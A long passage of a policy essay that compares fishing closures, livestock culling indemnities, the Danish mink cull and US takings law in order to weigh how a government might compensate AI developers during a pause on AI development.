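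Some witnesses treated the payments as a condition of obeying the moratorium. "If the funding is over, in our eyes the moratorium is over," one said, "and we are going fishing." Audiences loudly approved of such remarks. But the speakers wanted the committee to extend the payments, so they had a reason to exaggerate their threats. Studies of other fisheries offer better evidence on compliance. Calling the money compensation might have reduced the resentment, but it would also have meant admitting fault and would have made it harder to stop paying while the fishery was closed.

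### When the halt outlasted the money

The government had written to recipients that they would remain eligible for TAGS support until 8 May 1999. Some had used these letters as collateral for bank loans, and witnesses called the programme's early end a broken contract. The fishers had only these letters to rely on, whereas an act of parliament had granted the German nuclear operators their allowances. TAGS also had a fixed budget, and more people had joined the programme than the budget could support.

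In June 1998, about ten weeks before the payments were due to stop, the government announced a $730 million plan that made up much of the difference. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A Recent Account of Canada's Atlantic Cod Fishery*, the plan included $180 million in final lump sums to replace the missing year of TAGS. Officials had expected to save $170 million by ending TAGS early, so the decision saved little, and it caused two years of anxiety.

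The plan also included $250 million for more licence buyouts, and the minister said it was the last chance to leave the cod fishery with government help. A small commercial fishery for northern cod reopened in 1999, but the government closed it again in 2003 and announced another $50 million for the people and communities affected. The government had already spent $3.9 billion on support for the Atlantic fishing industry between 1992 and 2001.

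A fixed budget was reasonable for a two-year closure. But by June 1993, scientists did not expect a significant recovery before the late 1990s, and nobody could say when the fishery would reopen. Promising weekly payments until the fishery reopened would have left taxpayers with an unlimited bill and given ministers a reason to reopen it too soon. A lump sum in 1994 might have worked better. If people could have kept it after finding other work, they would not have lost money by leaving the fishery, and fishers selling their licences would not have demanded extra for giving up future support. But some would have spent the money long before the cod returned, and the government would probably have faced pressure to pay again.

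The length of a standby AI pause could be just as hard to predict if the government would lift it only once researchers had solved a particular safety problem. A compensation budget based on an optimistic estimate of its length could run out while the danger remained.

The government fully ended the cod moratorium in 2024. In June 2026 the fisheries department rated the stock healthy and raised quotas by 55%, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone’* (2026). Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* puts the new commercial quota at 59,000 tonnes a year, compared with a limit of 266,000 tonnes in 1988.

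## Whether payments make fishers obey closures

In 1997, some Newfoundland fishers warned members of parliament that they would go back to sea if their income support ended. Fishing closures in other countries are better evidence on whether payment keeps boats ashore, because many recur every year and only some fishers are paid.

### Rice for hilsa fishers

Hilsa is the most important fish in Bangladesh, and up to 500,000 people make a living catching it. From 2003 the government banned fishing for young hilsa, or jatka, between November and July, and closed five sanctuaries to fishing for two months a year. It also bans hilsa fishing for about three weeks each October, when the fish breed. It gives rice to some affected households, and in 2014 it allocated 224,102 households 40 kg a month each for four months. The rice isn't formally conditional on staying ashore, but officials expect it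 to help keep fishers there.

Bladon, Mohammed and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the ecological and social targeting of a compensation scheme in Bangladesh*, interviewed 800 households in 19 villages. Of these households, 54% received rice. When asked how they coped during the bans, 40% said they mainly fished anyway (36% of recipients and 45% of the others). The interviewers had not offered illegal fishing as a possible answer.

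Receiving rice made no visible difference to whether households fished for jatka, the fish the rice was meant to protect. Among recipients, 53% said they did, compared with 52% of non-recipients. When asked about their neighbours' compliance, 66% of respondents said that few or no recipients obeyed the bans, and 78% said the same of non-recipients.

People who fished during the bans depended on fishing for more of their income and were much less likely to have another livelihood, but the survey didn't establish why they kept fishing.

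The nine-point gap between recipients and non-recipients may not be due to the rice. All 150 households surveyed in Chandpur district received it, and they made up about a third of the recipients in the survey. Chandpur also has relatively good monitoring. If 19% of its households fished during the bans, then recipients elsewhere must have fished at the same 45% rate as non-recipients, and better monitoring could explain the whole gap. Recipients may also have been less willing to admit to illegal fishing, for fear of losing their rice.

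Only 36% of respondents thought the government distributed the rice fairly. Everyone who thought so had received rice, but about a third of recipients thought the distribution was unfair. When asked who received the rice, 73% of respondents mentioned well-connected people. Bladon and colleagues calculated that if officials had chosen the households most dependent on fishing, much of Chandpur's rice would have gone to districts such as Bhola and Patuakhali. The actual distribution probably made the scheme less effective, since the most dependent households had the strongest reason to break the ban.

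### When the rice comes late

During the October 2025 ban, hundreds of men fished openly at more than 50 points along the Padma River, according to The Financial Express' *Fishermen defy hilsa ban over delayed aid, loan* (2025). Many said that their rice aid had not arrived and that they had loans to repay. One told the news agency UNB that the government had promised 25 kg of rice, but nobody had received more than 20 kg. The full 25 kg would give a household little more than a kilogram a day.

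Surveys support fishers' complaint that aid arrives late, although those caught breaking a ban have an obvious reason to blame the government. COAST Foundation, a Bangladeshi charity that campaigns for fishers, found that 56% of small-scale fishers got no aid during bans. The Financial Express' *Fishing ban deals impoverished fishermen a devastating blow* reports that 83%, presumably of those who did get aid, received it one to two months after the ban ended. About 70% took informal loans. The aid is rice, so when it comes late it can't feed families during the ban and is not much help in repaying those loans.

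Coverage looks much higher in official figures. The Daily Star's *Hilsa Ban Hardship* reports that the government could help 620,000 of about 742,000 hilsa fishers, or 84%, in one recent ban. People missing from the official count may explain part of the difference. In the two districts where UNB saw open fishing, 8,012 registered fishermen depended on hilsa, and at least 5,000 other people relied on the trade.

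In 2022 many fishers were still waiting for their rice near the end of the ban, and Mongabay's *Saving the economically important hilsa fish comes at a cost* (2022) reported allegations that local officials had embezzled some of it. Fishers interviewed for *Understanding Social-Ecological Challenges of a Small-Scale Hilsa (Tenualosa ilisha) Fishery in Bangladesh* wanted the aid before the ban began, and wanted the local fisheries office to hand it out instead of the local government. One asked for 90 kg of rice and 1,000 taka (about €12) a month.

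### Brazil's closed-season benefit

Brazil pays small-scale fishers more, and in cash. They receive the minimum wage for each month of a closed season, as FAO's *Evaluation of the impact of unemployment insurance* explains. The benefit cost US$2.96 billion between 2016 and 2020, according to *O Pagamento do seguro defeso no Brasil*.

The size of the payment does not seem to be the main influence on whether fishers obey a closure. Brazil pays its fishers more than Bangladesh does, but Corrêa and colleagues found that fishers in the Brazilian Amazon took the money and kept fishing during the closed season because the authorities enforced the ban weakly. *Factors influencing compliance of closed fishing season*, a study of Ghana, cites their work as a warning against relying on payment alone.

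The benefit also attracted claimants. The number of registered fishers rose by 58%, to 733,422 in 2020. Some may have fished for years and registered only to get the benefit, while others may have taken up fishing to qualify or falsely claimed to fish. Bladon and colleagues cite research that found the payments did increase the number of fishers. The new fishers add to the cost of the programme, and they also harm the fish because they go out when the season reopens.

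In 2015 the Brazilian government was cutting its budget and believed that fraud in the scheme was widespread. It suspended the closed season, officially so that it could check the register. ((o))eco's *Governo libera pesca em época de reprodução dos peixes* points out that fishers can't collect the benefit while they are allowed to work. Lifting the ban therefore saved the government money. In Canada, open-ended payments might similarly have tempted ministers to reopen the cod fishery too soon.

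### Ghana's closed season

In 2019, Ghana extended a yearly closed season, usually in July, to its canoe fishers. It gave out some relief, but most fishers in the Ghanaian compliance study said they had received none, so this case is close to a closure without payment.

For that study, researchers surveyed 200 households in the towns of Apam and Winneba in 2021. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.57 for the item on compensation for not fishing, 1.71 for the claim that officials enforced the penalties, and 4.60 for the item on taking part in decisions before the ban. Statistical tests linked compliance to compensation, enforcement, consultation and the support of traditional leaders, but not to knowing the penalties. These tests can detect a link between two answers but can't show which way it runs or what causes it.

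Most canoe fishers nevertheless seem to have obeyed. Mensah, Amoah and colleagues (2024), in *The closed fishing season policy in Ghana*, interviewed 80 people and concluded that compliance was high, with isolated violations mainly by people short of money. Interviewees thought the government's relief was inadequate, late and unfairly shared, but a community leader in Winneba said no local fisherman had dared to go to sea. The canoe owners' association also reported general compliance in July 2024 (Sawer 2024, *Fisheries closed season generally complied with by Farmers*). Local leaders and the association had a reputation to protect, so they may have overlooked some night fishing. But a canoe leaving a crowded beach is hard to hide, and the chief fisherman has real authority there.

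Fishers who obeyed the July closure did not necessarily fish less over the year. Kujenga Amani's *Getting Conservation Right in Ghana's Artisanal Fisheries Sector* (2026) describes a project that has studied the closure since 2024, starting with more than 830 participants in 15 communities. Fishers said they worked harder before and after the closure to make up the lost income. Many communities also dropped their traditional weekly rest day for months beforehand.

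Ghana's closure lost its legitimacy even though most people obeyed it. The same project found that 82% of fishers thought conservation measures were necessary, but only 26% thought the July closure was effective. They preferred May or June, when rough seas keep many canoes ashore anyway. Payments would have eased the hardship but not resolved their objection to the timing. In February 2026 the fisheries minister announced that that year's closed season would not apply to canoe fishers in its existing form, and promised to revive the weekly rest days.

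### California's late cheques

California closed its commercial salmon fishery in 2023 because forecasts of returning fish were low, and kept it closed in 2024 and 2025. State lawmakers asked for federal disaster aid in April 2023. The US Commerce Department allocated $20.6 million on 1 February 2024 (NOAA Fisheries, *U.S. Department of Commerce Allocates Over $20.6M in Fishery Disaster Funding*, 2024). Its fisheries agency, NOAA, approved the relief programme only in January 2025 (CFSI, *2023 Salmon Disaster Updates from the March 18, 2025 Meeting*, 2025). Fishers could apply from March. The Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission, which handled the payments, mailed the cheques on 11 July 2025, 27 months after lawmakers had asked for aid.

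Aid for the 2024 closure is taking even longer. NOAA announced $21.3 million on 17 June 2026, and the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission (2026) expects fishers to start receiving it in the summer or early autumn of 2027. Once NOAA invites an application, the body that will distribute the money has 120 days to apply, and the government then has up to 90 days to approve the grant. Individual fishers usually get at least another 90 days to submit their claims. Another round of disaster funding in October 2026 covered California's sea urchin fishery but not the state's salmon fishers.

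The payments also fell short of the losses. NOAA Fisheries (2024) estimated that commercial fishers lost $15.0 million in revenue in 2023 and awarded them $10.1 million, about two-thirds. Garcia Takata reports in *NOAA to allocate $21.3 million in support of California's beleaguered commercial salmon* that the governor's office estimated total losses from the first two closed seasons at about $90 million. The two awards total less than half of that. When the commercial fleet went back to sea in 2026, it had received federal disaster cheques for one of the three closed seasons.

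Fishers were angry about the delay. "We still haven't received anything from the first one," Tim Obert, a Santa Cruz fisherman, told ABC 17 News in 2024. But the Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations supported the second closure before its members had received anything for the first. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife quoted the federation's president as saying the salmon needed a chance to recover. Members who planned to stay in the business stood to gain from that recovery.

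California's salmon closure is weak evidence on whether late payment leads to illegal fishing, because commercial crews normally sell their catch to licensed buyers and a fleet could hardly have carried on in secret. But a cheque that arrives 27 months later doesn't help fishers make boat payments during the closure, and it gives them good reason to doubt the next promise of aid.

### Separating payment from enforcement

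Governments often compensate fishers and police them at the same time. During one ban in Chandpur, officials gave fishermen 25 kg of rice each, but also held 64 sessions of mobile courts, which try offenders on the spot, and jailed 119 fishermen, UNB reported. If fishing had fallen, nobody could have told how much was due to the rice. While handing out relief packages in Ghana, officials also warned fishers not to break the ban.

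Before-and-after comparisons have the same problem. *Modeling of Fish Seizures After the Implementation of the Closed Fishing Season* used records of illegal catches in the Amazon basin from 1992 to 2017. Without the closed-season law, seizures were high while the rivers were rising, and they grew over time. But the law introduced a ban and a subsidy together, and the number of seizures depends on how hard the authorities look for illegal catches.

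Another problem is that people lie about breaking the law. To reduce this, Bui, Quach and colleagues used a randomised response technique in central Vietnam. In a typical version, each person secretly rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and tells the truth on any other number. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but researchers can still estimate how many people broke the law. If 300 of 600 people say "yes", about 100 of them did so because they rolled a one. The other 200 are among the roughly 400 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about half have fished illegally. Bui and colleagues found that fishers were more likely to comply if they thought the rules legitimate and understood the environmental harm, while material incentives had limited effects. The technique makes answers more honest, but it can't show what caused fishers to comply.

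J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing* describes a randomized trial in Chile that compared ways of enforcing a seasonal ban on hake. Its results led the government to expand a campaign aimed at consumers. The trial tested inspections and public information, but did not pay anyone to obey the ban.

An experiment in Indonesia did test payment, by offering fishers money to release endangered fish. According to the University of Oxford, they released 71% of the wedgefish they caught and 4% of the hammerhead sharks. But some crews caught more of these fish to collect more money. Compared with the control group, wedgefish deaths fell by only 25%, and hammerhead deaths rose by 44%. For example, a crew that normally catches and keeps ten wedgefish would still kill seven if payment led it to catch 25 and release 18. Counting only the releases would have made the scheme look far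 more effective than it was. The charity that ran it has since capped the number of releases it pays for.

This experiment paid for each fish released, but closed-season benefits pay people for a period without fishing, so the same trick wouldn't work. Bangladesh could run a more direct test. It can't afford rice for every hilsa fisher, so it could use a lottery to choose some of the villages that get rice, or to decide which villages get it before the ban and which after. Patrols that didn't know the lottery results could then count boats in both groups.

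### From households to large companies

Poor fishers are unusually sensitive to the amount and timing of aid because they have to eat and repay loans during the closure. A large AI developer with billions in the bank could wait two years for compensation, but a start-up that needs new funding every year might not survive that long. Small payments are also unlikely to influence a large developer. If it broke an AI pause, it would probably do so to get ahead of its rivals, and it might value that lead much more than a payment based on its ordinary profits.

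An AI pause would be easier to enforce than a fishing closure in some ways. The largest training runs need data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find more easily than a small boat on the Padma at night. But research on better algorithms needs far less equipment and would be harder to detect. The government could also pay developers an instalment after each inspection they pass, which would give them more reason to comply than fishers in Bangladesh have, since they receive rice whether or not they obey the closure.

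The ways fishers get round closures apply better to an AI pause than their hardship does. Ghanaian crews fished harder before the July closure, and developers who expected a pause could rush to finish their biggest training runs. In Brazil, people registered as fishers when doing so entitled them to payments. If a pause law compensated "frontier developers", more companies would claim to be frontier developers, unless the law counted only work they had documented before the government proposed compensation.

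## Payments for culled animals and the Danish mink order

Livestock farmers in many countries have a firmer promise of compensation than fishers in Bangladesh, who often can't tell whether their rice will arrive before a ban ends. The law sets out before any outbreak how the state will value the animals it kills to stop a disease. A farmer who reports an infection loses the herd but receives an indemnity, a payment set by those rules. Governments have made such promises since the nineteenth century. Stopping an outbreak on the first farm is far cheaper than on the fiftieth, and the first farmer usually notices the disease before any official does.

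### When reporting pays

Suppose a farmer with a flock worth $100,000 sees the first signs of a disease. If the farmer reports it, officials kill the birds and keep the barns empty for months, which costs another $40,000 in lost business. If the farmer keeps quiet and isn't caught, the birds fetch $60,000 in a quick sale and the business carries on. If inspectors find out, the farmer loses the flock without compensation, loses the same $40,000 in business and pays a $25,000 fine.

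Compared with reporting an outbreak and receiving no indemnity, a farmer who hides it gains $100,000 if it stays hidden (the sale plus the avoided closure) and loses $25,000 if inspectors discover it. If inspectors discover 40% of hidden outbreaks, the average gain from hiding one is 0.6 × 100,000 − 0.4 × 25,000 = $50,000, so the indemnity must be more than half the flock's value to make reporting the better choice. If they discover only 20%, the average gain is $75,000 and the indemnity must be more than 75% of the flock's value.

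A high indemnity rate, however, weakens the farmer's incentive to prevent infection. Suppose netting and disinfectant cost $5,500 and cut the chance of infection by ten percentage points. With a 75% indemnity, an infection costs the farmer $25,000 for the birds and $40,000 for the closure, so the precautions save $6,500 on average, more than they cost. With a 100% indemnity, an infection costs the farmer only the $40,000, so the precautions save $4,000 on average and the farmer loses money by buying them.

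The farmer stops buying precautions once the rate passes 85%. Any rate between 75% and 85% would therefore encourage both reporting and prevention in this example. But if inspectors discovered only one hidden outbreak in ten, farmers would report only at rates above 87.5%, and no single rate could encourage both. The government would then have to inspect more, raise the fine, or pay only those farmers who had taken precautions.

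International guidance falls in a similar range. A World Bank seminar series on bird flu recommended paying more than half of an animal's market value, and ideally 75% to 90%. Poultry World's *Bird flu fight needs more funds* describes a report by international organisations that gave the same range. The report added that other countries might have to pay where a government could not afford to, since every developed country gains when the disease stops spreading. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, warned Latin American governments that encouraging farmers to report disease may take a payment equal to the animal's value or higher, but that payments that high are expensive and can greatly weaken farmers' precautions.

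Late payment also weakens the incentive to report outbreaks. A Vietnamese official told the World Bank seminar that farmers needed timely payment from funds that were already available. An $80,000 indemnity that arrives a year late is worth only about $67,000 to a farmer who borrows at 20% interest. In the example, where inspectors discover 20% of hidden outbreaks, that delay makes concealment the better choice.

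### Bird flu on American poultry farms

The United States pays more than the World Bank's range. When the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) orders a flock destroyed because of bird flu, it pays the birds' fair market value, but it does not pay for the months when the barns stand empty. The payment covers only birds that officials destroy, and the virus can kill most of a chicken flock within days, so a farmer who delays reporting soon has few live birds left to be paid for. Losing that payment is probably a stronger reason to report than any fine.

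The 2014–15 outbreak of highly pathogenic avian influenza cost nearly $1 billion, including $200 million in indemnities, according to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024). The outbreak that began in 2022 had cost more than $1.4 billion by November 2024, of which $1.25 billion was indemnity and compensation. By then, 67 commercial farms had been infected at least twice, and 19 of them at least three times. APHIS had paid these 67 farms about $227 million in indemnities, an average of more than $3 million each.

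APHIS at first paid owners in full even if they had no plan for keeping the virus out. In 2016 it began requiring larger farms to state that they had a biosecurity plan and were following it. A 2018 rule added an audit every two years, but the auditors checked only documents, so they could miss a hole in the barn wall or spilled feed outside that attracted wild birds.

Under a third rule, which took effect on 31 December 2024, a farm that restocks without passing an inspection gets no indemnity if the new birds have to be destroyed. An infected farm has to pass an inspection before it restocks, normally in person, and another by video every six months until its state is free of the disease. Uninfected farms in a buffer zone, usually 3 to 10 km from an infected one, have to pass a video inspection before they bring in new birds. Small farms are exempt, but they raise less than 1% of the country's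 broiler chickens and less than 3% of its turkeys.

APHIS justified the rule partly by moral hazard. Its best evidence that inspections help comes from previously infected farms that had volunteered for an audit. None of them caught the virus again within 180 days of the audit and restocking. But farmers who volunteer are probably more careful than those who don't. The repeat infections also don't prove carelessness. APHIS found that wild birds were the main source of the outbreak and that turkey farms near wetlands were at higher risk, and farmers can't move their farms.

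The rule may also discourage some reporting. A farmer who restocks without passing the inspection would get no indemnity, and so has the same reason to hide an infection as a farmer in a country that pays nothing. The 2024 notice gives evidence about reinfection but no estimate of how much indemnities affect reporting. Measuring that effect would be difficult, because no government wants to run an experiment that leaves half its farmers unpaid. APHIS (2025) reopened the rule for public comment until April 2025, and the rule drew 620 comments in all. In February 2025 the Agriculture Department had announced up to $1 billion more to fight bird flu, including $500 million for biosecurity and $400 million for relief to farmers.

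### Payments for lost milk

In March 2024 officials found the virus in dairy cattle. Most infected cows recover, so the government didn't order farmers to kill them, and the main loss was milk. From July 2024 the Agriculture Department paid farmers 90% of the value of the lost milk. It assumed that a sick cow gives no milk for 21 days and half the usual amount for another seven, or 24.5 days of lost production in total. For a cow that normally gives $14 worth of milk a day, the payment was about $309.

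A dairy farmer has more reason to hide an infection than a poultry farmer, because a sick cow will probably be milked again within a month. Farmers could collect the money only if a government laboratory confirmed a positive test, so the payments gave them a reason to test. But in December 2024 the department also ordered a national milk testing programme, which could find infected herds whether or not their owners reported them. Any later change in the number of known cases therefore can't be attributed to the payments alone.

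An AI developer whose own tests reveal a dangerous ability in a model faces a decision similar to the farmer's. Reporting the result may lead the government to order a pause, while keeping quiet lets the developer go on to sell a model that might earn billions. If outsiders had little chance of discovering the danger, an indemnity large enough to outweigh those earnings could be unaffordable. Independent testing of every frontier model, similar to the milk programme, would reduce the indemnity needed.

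### An order without a law

Denmark was one of the world's largest producers of mink fur when COVID-19 reached its farms in June 2020. The virus spread among the animals, mutated and passed back to people. *Vurdering af risikoreducerende tiltag forbundet med SARS-CoV-2 og hold af mink* (Boklund, Lohse and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the mink variant contributed to about 4,000 human cases. From October the authorities culled infected herds and every herd within 7.8 km of them. On 4 November Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers would have to kill every mink in the country, including the breeding animals. She said the mutations might stop future vaccines from working properly.

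The government had no legal power to order the killing of healthy herds outside the 7.8 km zones. Hansen's *Det danske minkerhverv* recounts that on 22 September the food minister had approved a document stating that culling those herds would require a change in the law. The food agency nevertheless wrote to all mink farmers on 6 November to tell them to kill their animals, although only 290 of Denmark's 1,147 fur farms ever had a confirmed infection. Four days later it sent a second letter explaining that this was only a request for healthy farms outside the zones. Parliament didn't pass the necessary law until 21 December.

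The government also offered farmers a bonus for killing their mink quickly. It had first proposed 20 Danish kroner (DKK) per mink, but on 16 November it agreed with its allies in parliament to pay DKK 30 for each animal killed by 19 November. DKNYT's *Minkavlere får forhøjet bonus for at slå mink hurtigt ihjel* reports that farmers in seven municipalities in northern Jutland would get DKK 40 if they had finished the killing by 12 November. A farmer with 10,000 mink could receive DKK 300,000 to 400,000.

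Officials issued the detailed rules for the bonus only in February 2021, when the animals were dead and could not be recounted. One farmer received DKK 7,350 for 245 mink and appealed, saying that the herd had been larger. The environment and food appeals board (Miljø- og Fødevareklagenævnet) rejected the appeal in *MRF 2022.78* (2022) because the farmer could not prove the herd's size.

Hundreds of farmers killed their herds within weeks, before parliament had passed the law and before they knew how much they would be paid for losing their farms. The bonus gave farmers with healthy herds a reason not to use their right to wait. After the second letter, a farmer with 10,000 mink could lawfully have waited for parliament to vote, but waiting past 19 November would have lost the farmer DKK 300,000 of the bonus.

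It is hard to say how much of this obedience was due to the bonus. The first letter had given farmers the impression that they had no choice, and many were afraid of the virus. Farmers also normally kill most of their mink for fur in November, keeping only the breeding animals, which make up about a fifth of the stock. The bonus probably did more to speed up the killing of these breeding animals, without which the industry could not easily start again.

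### The inquiry

A commission set up by parliament reported in June 2022 that Frederiksen's office had acted in a highly blameworthy way, which led to the "gross misleading of mink breeders and the public" and to clearly illegal instructions to the authorities. But The Copenhagen Post's *PM's conduct was "grossly misleading and clearly illegal"* reports that the commission also found Frederiksen had not known the order was unlawful or intended to break the law. The food minister had already resigned in November 2020. Frederiksen apologised to the farmers and their families but stood by the decision, according to DW.

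Many farmers had obeyed the order without thinking it legitimate. Tage Pedersen, who chaired the fur breeders' association, complained in December 2020 that power was centralised and not open to negotiation, when experts should have discussed the options together. The public's view was less clear. One of Frederiksen's allies forced an early election over the affair in autumn 2022, and Frederiksen's party came first.

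A standby AI pause should avoid this failure, because parliament would grant the power to halt development before anyone needed it. An emergency might still go beyond what the law covered. Suppose the law allowed the government to stop only training runs above a certain size, and officials decided that smaller ones were dangerous too. If they offered a bonus to every developer that stopped within a week, most might comply without asking whether the order was lawful. Their compliance would be useful, but it would not prove that they thought the order was legitimate.

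### The bill for the mink

The government and four other parties agreed on compensation on 25 January 2021. The agreement would pay farmers for mink they had killed but not skinned, for lost earnings from 2022 to 2030, and for the value their barns and cages would still have had in 2030. Feed suppliers, auction houses and other businesses that depended on mink would be paid for the part of their business they lost. Much of the money was bound to go to lenders, since the industry owed about DKK 8.5 billion, according to Finansministeriet's *Samlet erstatning mv. til minkavlere og følgeerhverv* (2021).

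The parties based future earnings on the average price of mink skins over the previous ten years, leaving out the highest and the lowest. Prices had been falling since 2015, and more than a quarter of the farms had disappeared by 2019, so the average was generous unless prices were about to recover. They might have recovered, because so many Danish mink were gone from the market.

The table compares the January 2021 estimate, as Hansen gives it, with one the food ministry (Fødevareministeriet, 2025) sent to parliament in September 2025. Amounts are in billions of kroner, and the categories don't match exactly.

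| Item | January 2021 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closure compensation for farmers | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| Closure compensation for dependent businesses | 3.0–4.0 | 4.0 |
| Unskinned mink, speed bonus and other payments | 2.1–3.1 | 4.3 |
| Demolishing farms | 1.5–2.7 | 4.3 |
| Administration | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Total | 15.6–18.8 | 29.0 |

The latest cost estimate, from early 2026, is DKK 29.1 billion, or about €3.9 billion. In October 2020, before the order, the ministry had told parliament that killing all the mink would cost about DKK 5 billion, a figure that excluded the permanent loss of the industry. Hansen, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, doubts the government would have gone ahead if it had known the cost would reach DKK 19 billion. A duty to pay can restrain a government only if ministers know roughly what they will owe.

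Denmark may also have paid more than the law required. In a parliamentary question to the food ministry, the MP Zenia Stampe cited a report by the news outlet Zetland about an estimate made in the business ministry during the negotiations. The estimate suggested that the courts would have awarded the industry a little over DKK 4 billion, plus DKK 2 to 3 billion for the mink killed in 2020.

Administration now makes up more than a tenth of the total. An indemnity scheme pays a known rate per animal, but the Danish valuation commissions have to estimate nine years of lost earnings for each farm. The Danish food ministry (Fødevareministeriet) said in January 2025 that the rules were far more detailed than those for ordinary expropriation, and it expected three-quarters of the cases to go to a second round. These administrative costs are the settlement costs in Michelman's rule, and they can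 be large even when everyone agrees that the state should pay.

The compensation process has also been slow. By October 2026 only 43% of mink businesses had received their final closure compensation and nearly 700 were still waiting, according to Ipsen's *Kun 43 procent af minkvirksomhederne har fået endelig nedlukningserstatning* (2026). The European Commission's approval of the aid expires in April 2027 and can't be extended, so officials are hurrying to decide who qualifies before then and setting the amounts later. B.T.'s *Sidste minkavlere må vente til 2028 for at få erstatningssag afgjort* (2026) says the last cases should now finish in the third quarter of 2028, almost eight years after the order.

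### From a temporary ban to the end of an industry

The law of December 2020 banned mink farming only until the end of 2021, and Frederiksen said the government had not decided to close the industry. Farmers who wanted to return could choose a "dormancy" scheme, which covered their costs while they waited and the loss of their breeding animals but paid nothing for buildings or machinery. Only farmers who closed permanently could receive compensation for lost future earnings. The current rules from Fødevareministeriet define permanent closure as stopping production until the end of 2030.

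Closing a farm paid far better than making it dormant. The ministry estimated in January 2025 that closure compensation would average DKK 986 for each skin a farm produced in a year, or almost DKK 10 million for a farm producing 10,000. The 2021 agreement set aside DKK 8.9 billion for farmers who closed and only DKK 60 million for the dormancy scheme.

Very few farmers chose dormancy. Parliament had extended the ban by a year, so farmers could not start again until 2023. Boklund and colleagues used the number of applicants to predict that Denmark would have 15 to 30 mink herds that year. Even if dormancy applicants owned all of those herds, that would be no more than about 3% of the farms that existed in 2020. In January 2025 Denmark had five mink farms with 36,768 animals, compared with about 15 million animals before the cull. Fødevareministeriet reported that nine of the 13 companies that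 owned herds on those farms had received start-up aid of €20,000 each.

The terms were not the only reason so few farmers came back. About a week after the order, long before anyone agreed on compensation, the farmers' auction house, Kopenhagen Fur, announced that it would close. The breeding animals were dead. A mink farm also needs feed suppliers and an auction house, which need many farms to stay in business. The breeders' association advised its members against dormancy because these shared companies would be gone for good. Generous payments for leaving made this worse, since every farmer who took the money left the suppliers with fewer customers, and the suppliers were being paid for their losses too.

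The few farmers who did return now face a ban as well. In June 2025 the EU added mink to its list of invasive species, which will ban mink farming from August 2027, with a two-year transition period. The Danish government of the time decided to apply for an exemption. A new coalition, which also included the Social Democrats, dropped the plan in October 2026 on animal welfare grounds, when Denmark had seven mink farms (Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd's *Danmark søger ikke om en særordning for mink* (2026)). An opposition MP accused the government of breaking a promise. At a hearing in November the minister could not say what compensation, if any, would follow (Wolfenberg's *DD-beskyldning om tillidsbrud i regeringens kovending i minksagen* (2026)). An industry with more than a thousand farms might have been able to resist more strongly.

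AI developers' computers would survive a pause better than the breeding mink survived the cull, but their research teams might break up and would be hard to rebuild. If a pause law paid developers for years of lost profits on condition that they left the field, many of the weaker ones would take the money, and their staff and suppliers would move on. That might suit a government that wanted the industry to shrink, but one that meant the halt to be temporary would have to make waiting at least as attractive as leaving, for instance by paying salaries and rent throughout the pause.

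## Halts without payment in American law

Denmark committed billions of euros in compensation when it closed its mink farms. American governments have shut gold mines, drilling rigs and restaurants, and courts have usually found that the governments owed the owners nothing. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". The legal question is therefore whether a halt is a taking, a government act that deprives an owner of property and so requires payment.

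### When a restriction becomes a taking

If the government seizes or occupies property, it nearly always has to pay, even if it takes very little. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a cable television box on a landlord's roof. A halt usually leaves the owner in possession, so it counts as a taking only if a court finds that it restricts the use of the property heavily enough. Lawyers call this a regulatory taking, and courts use two main tests to identify one.

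The total-loss rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state banned building on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a state must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless older rules of property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. But the Court said that owners of personal property, which means almost everything except land and buildings, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is sale.

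Most other cases fall under *Penn Central* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal in New York wanted to build an office tower on top of the station, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

- how much the restriction reduces the economic value of the property;
- how far it upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested;
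- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure.

The station could go on earning money as it had for decades, so the city owed nothing. The factors have no fixed weights, which makes results hard to predict. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, calls the meaning of the third factor "often mysterious".

Owners can lose nearly all of their property's value and still not qualify for compensation. In 1915 the Supreme Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard in a residential area without paying, although the land was worth about $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) it had let Kansas ban brewing without compensating brewery owners, because lawmakers may stop uses of property that they consider harmful to health or safety. German judges can require partial payment or extra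 time for an owner whose burden is excessive, but an American court that finds no taking can't award even a smaller sum under the Fifth Amendment.

### The order that closed the gold mines

In 1942 the United States was short of copper and of experienced miners to dig it. On 8 October the War Production Board, which controlled industrial supplies, ordered all but small gold mines to close because the war effort did not need gold. The mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. The board expected the order to free equipment and hoped the gold miners would move to copper mines, though it had no power to make them. It revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after almost 33 months.

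Congress did not pass bills to compensate the owners, but in 1952 it allowed them to sue even if the deadline had passed. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the federal government, decided that six companies deserved compensation. It rejected the claims of three others because they could not show that they could have kept mining without the order. An AI developer that was already short of money or electricity before a pause could face the same problem.

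The government estimated that its total liability might reach $30 million to $60 million, and appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). The majority reasoned that the government had never occupied the mines and had no use for them or their gold. The government had only wanted the mines to stop using scarce equipment and labour. The majority also reasoned that losing the most profitable use of property was not necessarily a taking, and that temporary losses of income were insignificant beside the lives and freedom that people lose without compensation in a war.

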